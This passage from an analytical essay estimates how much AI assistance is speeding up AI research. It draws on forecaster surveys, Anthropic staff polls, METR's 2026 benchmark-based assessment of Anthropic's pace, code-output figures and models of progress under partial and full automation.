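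Experience with a tool doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. The developers in METR's trial lowered their estimates only from 24% to 20% after weeks of work, and Copilot users estimated no more accurately than people who had watched a demonstration. Staff at AI companies who use agents every day may also misjudge how much they gain. METR says the early-2025 trial is the only study it knows of that compares a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure, so the size of the error for AI researchers using current agents is unknown.

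METR's developers recorded their time accurately and could tell which tasks would benefit more from AI. Forecasters could therefore ask researchers to rank the parts of a project by how much AI would speed them up, and use time records to find out how long each part takes. Forecasters would still need an experiment to measure the size of each speedup, at least for the parts that AI can already do.

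## Reports and measurements from inside AI companies

For AI research, the nearest substitutes for such an experiment are companies' surveys of their own staff and records of how fast their models improve. Both describe laboratories that AI has only partly automated. Forecasters who use interviews and polls infer how fast AI will improve from what researchers say about their work, and the companies' surveys and records can still be used to test that inference.

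### The late-2024 survey and its adjustment

While preparing AI 2027, the forecasters sent researchers a form with an optional question about the current "productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance". This is the progress multiplier for the whole company, not the respondent's own gain. In an online discussion in 2025, Lifland said that four researchers at leading AI companies had put it at about 1.1 to 1.2. When a reader asked for details, he listed five answers: 1.05 to 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. Most were from November 2024. The lowest was also the most recent. It was given in March 2025 by someone who had left frontier research.

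The AI 2027 website nevertheless showed a multiplier of 1.05 for December 2024, rising to 1.2 in August 2025. Lifland gave two main reasons for the lower figure. First, the survey compared current progress with a world that had no AI from after 2022, while the website's comparison also allowed AI from 2023, though he doubted that this had changed the answers much. Second, he thought that researchers tend to start from how much faster they themselves work and then allow too little for the limits set by computing power and data, which AI help doesn't increase. Answers elsewhere on the form suggested that at least two respondents had not understood the difference between labour and progress.

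Lifland could not remember exactly how the forecasters had arrived at 1.05. He thought they had mostly estimated it from their own views and then checked it against the survey.

The reader objected that cutting a 20% gain to 5% after seeing the answers could hide a real signal, and asked whether the forecasters could set the correction in advance or find a question that needed none. Lifland replied that he would adjust less if respondents explained how they had used their estimates of labour to estimate progress.

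He also said that the cut should be measured by the exponent that turns 1.2 into 1.05, which is about 0.27, rather than as a 75% reduction. If the respondents had reported a labour speedup, that is an ordinary conversion, within the range of 0.1 to 0.35 that Kwa later used for the exponent on labour. But if they had already allowed for computing power, as the question required, the forecasters corrected for it a second time. The form didn't ask for reasoning, so nobody can tell which happened.

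The choice hardly affects a forecast at these low values, but it matters much more for the gains that staff report now. With the same exponent, a labour speedup of 12 becomes a progress multiplier of only 1.9.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has polled its staff several times, usually about their own productivity. The last column of the table converts their answers into a speedup in overall AI progress, using a rule from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Under that rule, if labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress speeds up by the square root of the labour speedup. The conversion also assumes, as before, that software accounts for half of overall progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in METR's Anthropic assessment.

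| Date | Respondents | Reported productivity compared with no AI | Implied speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | average 1.5 | 1.1 |
| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 18, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | median 2, mean 3.2 | 1.2 |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 16 | median 2, mean 2.5 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 130 | geometric mean about 4 | 1.5 |
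| October 2026 (best internal model) | staff voting on Slack | average about 12 | 2.2 |

In the first survey, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked staff how much of their work involved Claude and how much it raised their productivity, both at the time and a year earlier. Respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28%, and were 50% more productive, up from 20%. They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Some of that work may be worth little, and METR later tried to measure this difference between speed and value in its own survey. Huang and colleagues did not estimate how much the productivity gain would speed up AI progress.

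The next two polls appeared in system cards, the documents on abilities and risks that Anthropic publishes with its models. Anthropic ran them mainly to find out whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. None of the 16 people asked about Opus 4.6 thought it could, even with three months of work on the software around it. They estimated their own productivity gains at between 30% and 700%. The group was small and chosen partly for heavy use, so its answers are weak evidence about the company as a whole.

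METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February and thought the survey cited in it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them, and said that, in its experience, people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also objected that the argument overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before AI could fully replace researchers.

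Readers outside the company were also sceptical. In a LessWrong thread started by the user wunan, one person wrote that the Opus 4.5 figures, taken at face value, meant that even AI 2027 had underestimated progress, but suspected the figures were inflated. Someone else didn't believe them, citing METR's first trial. But a twofold productivity gain becomes a software multiplier of 1.4 under the square-root rule, or 1.2 with the exponent of 0.27, and the AI 2027 website gave 1.3 for December 2025. Even if the heavy users were right about themselves and typical of their colleagues, their answers would imply roughly the multiplier that AI 2027 had predicted.

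Anthropic took the fourfold productivity gain reported in the Mythos poll seriously but argued that promising ideas still need computing power for tests at scale. It estimated that productivity would have to rise roughly another tenfold, to about 40 times the baseline, to double the overall pace of progress. If the relationship is a power law, a fourfold gain speeds progress up by a factor of 1.3, and a 12-fold gain by 1.6. Anthropic's conversion from productivity to progress is therefore much more conservative than Cotra's.

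The estimates rose from 1.5 to 12 in fourteen months, but the surveys differed too much for the trend to be extrapolated. The first covered a broad group using the tools of mid-2025, the next two covered small groups that included many enthusiasts, and the last was a count of emoji reactions. In the spring survey by METR (2026), technical workers at many organisations put the gain in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2. Anthropic's staff have better models and use them more, but they may also define productivity more generously.

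### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

In its November 2026 assessment, METR used benchmark scores to estimate how fast Anthropic is improving its models, so the main figure doesn't depend on employees' views of their own speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

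The benchmark measure, AECI, is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests into one score. METR fitted a trend to the scores of Anthropic's models between March 2024 and October 2025 and compared it with the trend since then. METR included models that Anthropic had never released, dating each by when most employees could use it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR worked from Anthropic's records of these models and did not ask to try them.

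AECI scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

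When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Brinsa also mentions that Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which would lower the baseline and raise the ratio.

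Including unreleased models makes a large difference to the estimated acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the estimate was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card and rose to 1.9 with the additional internal models. He says that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Such a jump would not be a progress multiplier, because it raises ability once without changing the later rate of improvement.

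METR's data are evidence against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. With so few models since Mythos, it is hard to distinguish this from METR's steeper trend.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the earlier period, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgment drew partly on evidence that readers cannot see. METR reports that Anthropic, which could redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing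 material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but not whether the redacted numbers were nearer 1.3 or 3. Much of the material also had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's statements had been close to this figure. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version with a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace, provided AI plausibly caused it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the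 early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company's pace can double for reasons unrelated to AI help, so a doubled pace alone doesn't establish a progress multiplier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which are a new kind of model rather than a faster way of doing research. The same problem had come up in the 2025 discussion of the survey, when the reader took a faster trend on one of METR's benchmarks as a sign that AI was speeding up research. Lifland thought reasoning models explained most of the change, and the reader came to agree that they fitted the timing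 better.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Staff judgments matter most for this estimate because a benchmark trend can't show what would have happened without AI. The team had to rely on interviews, internal records and its own sense of how the company works.

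Interviewees differed on what caused the speedup. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. METR also heard the Slack estimate of a 12-fold gain, but treated it as very loose evidence.

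The next table assumes the 80% figure is correct and applies it to different estimates of the pace. For example, a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace of 1. AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would raise the pace to 1.72. If computing power supplies half of progress, as is usually assumed, that corresponds to a software multiplier of 2.4.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with before | Part due to AI | Software progress multiplier |
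|---|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Its 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 | 1.8 to 3.9 |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| dprkay's jump and steeper trend | 1.63 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The 1.7 in the top row agrees with the figure Lifland and colleagues used to revise their forecast. It slightly understates the total help from AI, because AI was already contributing during the baseline period. If the software multiplier averaged 1.15 in those months, today's multiplier would be about 2.7 instead of 2.4.

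Cotra estimates how much labour would have to speed up to double the overall pace of progress. Software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which Cotra widens to between 2 and 3 because the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. Squaring this range gives a labour speedup of 4 to 9. But faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary speedup may be about 10, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast, which would achieve much more than having ten times as many researchers.

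Cotra says this agrees surprisingly well with the staff's estimate of 12. The agreement depends on giving labour and computing power equal weight. If labour had an exponent of 0.35, the top of Kwa's range, a software multiplier of 2.4 would require a labour speedup of 12 even before allowing for discoveries getting harder. At the middle of Kwa's range, the required speedup would be almost 50. In the AI Futures Model, coders would have to be about 20 times as fast if the ceiling on research speed is 15, and about 5 times as fast if it is 201. The staff's estimate is within the range of these results, but so are numbers several times smaller or larger.

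The comparison supports the direction of Lifland's correction. If staff are 12 times as productive and software is improving 2.4 times as fast, the progress multiplier is the productivity multiplier raised to a power of about 0.35, not far from the 0.27 implied by cutting 1.2 to 1.05. Treating the 12 as a progress multiplier would then overstate the speedup by a factor of five. The exponent is uncertain, though, because the table's progress multipliers, from 1.2 to 4.0, would put it anywhere between 0.07 and 0.56.

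### Code volume, releases and AI-led research

Anthropic also publishes figures for output, which do not depend on anyone's memory of working without AI. Kwa used the company's eightfold rise in merged code to estimate how much more its researchers were getting done, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. Under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

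The argument relies on coding being only one part of research. If output is the square root of the product of code and other work, as in METR's example of the engineer, then eight times the code with the same amount of other work raises output by a factof √8, or about 2.8. If instead every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, and coding and other work each used to take half of a researcher's time, then even instant coding could only double the amount of both. An eightfold rise in code rules out this second case, unless much of the new code is worth less than the old.

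That exception is a serious possibility. In a comment on Kwa's note, one person said the extra code let them test more product ideas more quickly, but they found good ones about as often as before.

Data on software in general show a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match, so the gain shrank at each stage the study tracked. These findings may not apply fully to AI research, because a release is not a research result and an AI laboratory may use extra code for experiments that never appear in a product.

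Newer figures from Anthropic make code volume look even less reliable as a measure of research. Infobae reported that, according to the company's October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Kwa's eightfold rise covered the previous quarter. The two figures have different baselines and may count code differently, but research at Anthropic cannot have sped up in three months by anything close to the ratio between them.

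In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people supervised the work. By Amdahl's law, if AI took over 26% of the work completely and changed nothing else, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a labour speedup of 6 or 10 must therefore come from AI help with work that people still lead, or from work that nobody would have done before. This fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

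### How the forecasts for 2026 compare

Most forecasters expected less acceleration than METR measured. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Such a large contribution from AI was also very unlikely under the AI Futures Model. Mowshowitz puts the measured pace several months ahead of AI 2027. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before the assessment, had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5.

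The surprise is smaller if one of the lower estimates is right. If the pace is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the overall speedup from AI is 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range. METR's alternative benchmark assumptions allow an even smaller speedup. METR's central judgment deserves more weight than the benchmark range alone would justify, because its team saw far more than the benchmarks. But anyone outside Anthropic who adopts that judgment is partly trusting the team's reading of the redacted evidence.

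The researchers in the 2024 survey could have been right despite the gap, because they were describing the tools available then, and a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.2 at the end of 2024 is compatible with 2.4 almost two years later. The measured pace is mainly evidence against forecasts of how quickly AI help would grow. It is weaker evidence about the older guesses of 5 and 25, which apply to milestones that Anthropic has not reached.

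### From partial to full automation

A forecaster needs to know how much labour AI has already added and how progress responds to additional labour to get from today's multiplier to one for a fully automated company. METR's result doesn't establish either. The table below starts from a software multiplier of 2.4 and shows what the multiplier would be in Forethought's scenario, which amounts to about 164 times the original labour after the penalty for parallel work.

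| Labour speedup behind today's 2.4 | Full automation if waiting for experiments takes a fixed time | Full automation under a power law with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.3 | 12 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

All six results are exactly consistent with a multiplier of 2.4 today. In the middle column, the company is close to its limit because faster labour has already removed most of the delay it can. In the last column, each further doubling of labour brings the same percentage gain as the one before. With the multiplier fixed at 2.4, a larger labour speedup today means a smaller gain later, because progress responds less to labour. So if staff have overestimated their 12-fold gain, full automation could speed up progress more than their answers imply.

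The table also holds research quality constant. People at Anthropic still make most of the important decisions about what to try, so current data are little help in estimating the gain from AI with better judgment than theirs. That gain accounts for much of the increase from 5 to 25 in AI 2027.

Partial automation can also hide the effect of automating the last few tasks. As long as people do 10% of research work at their old speed, Amdahl's law limits the labour speedup to tenfold. Near that limit, faster AI adds little, but the limit disappears once AI can do the remaining 10% too. A trend measured while people still do part of the work could therefore underestimate the next increase in speed, or overestimate it if chips are about to become the main constraint.

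Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on computing power and on how fast the remaining discoveries get harder. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That favours the last column of the table over the middle one, but outsiders cannot check how strongly because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.
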